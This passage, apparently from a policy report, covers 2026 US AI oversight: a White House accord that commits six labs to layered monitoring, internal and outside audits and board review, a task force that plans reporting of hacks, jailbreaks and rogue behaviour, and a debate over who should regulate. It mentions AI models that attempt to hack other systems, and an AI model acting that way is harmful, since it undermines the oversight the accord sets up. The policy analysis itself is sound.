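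Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, which want stronger regulation than Thierer does, urged Trump to publish the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and details of successful attacks would help criminals. Those reasons don't justify keeping secret how long the review lasts, which official decides, or how a company can object.

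### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two-page accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, commits them to four layers of checks:

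1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, but it created no legal duties. The White House commitments of 2023 didn't either, though most of them were less specific than the accord's outside audits and board committees. The accord's checks start during training, so they could catch a danger long before launch. But it gives neither the auditor nor any official the power to stop a release.

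Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs, including Andrew Ferguson of the FTC. Its first official meeting, on 15 October, set a deadline of mid-February 2027 for it to finish its work. According to Stan (2026) in *Trump's AI task force starts work and tells labs to report rogue behaviour*, the members commissioned a report on AI risks and planned a system for companies to report hacks and jailbreaks, but discussed no new laws or rules. They did warn companies that the task force would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

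The accord had no timetable until the companies met the task force in early December. On 3 December the White House published the dates they had agreed. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and release several new models before an auditor reported on any of them.

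### Which faults a law could fix

Many of the problems in June arose because officials had no law on dangerous models and improvised with one on exports. As a result, a rule about foreigners cut off Americans as well. The kind of law Sexton wants, which would require evidence, equal treatment and published reasons, could fix much of this. Anthropic asked for a similar process on the night it took Fable down, and repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to set standards, instead of officials deciding each case by private letter.

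Even with better procedures, experts would still disagree about how dangerous a particular weakness was, and officials would depend on companies for much of their information. Amazon, for example, was both Anthropic's business partner and a competitor in AI.

Ball would still give most of the work to licensed private auditors. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI reached the opposite conclusion and told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry." He thought the government should have the authority even though its present abilities were limited. The task force's auditors will not settle this disagreement, because the companies will hire them and keep the final decision.

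The events of June weaken the claim that government review must take years. Officials and OpenAI finished reviewing GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after its limited launch, and Anthropic had a new filter running within three weeks of the order. Some of that speed came from skipping the notice, published reasons and hearings that a fair process needs, so a lawful review would probably take longer. Both models were also easy to restrict because they ran on servers that American companies controlled or rented. Whether the restrictions prevented any attack is unknown.
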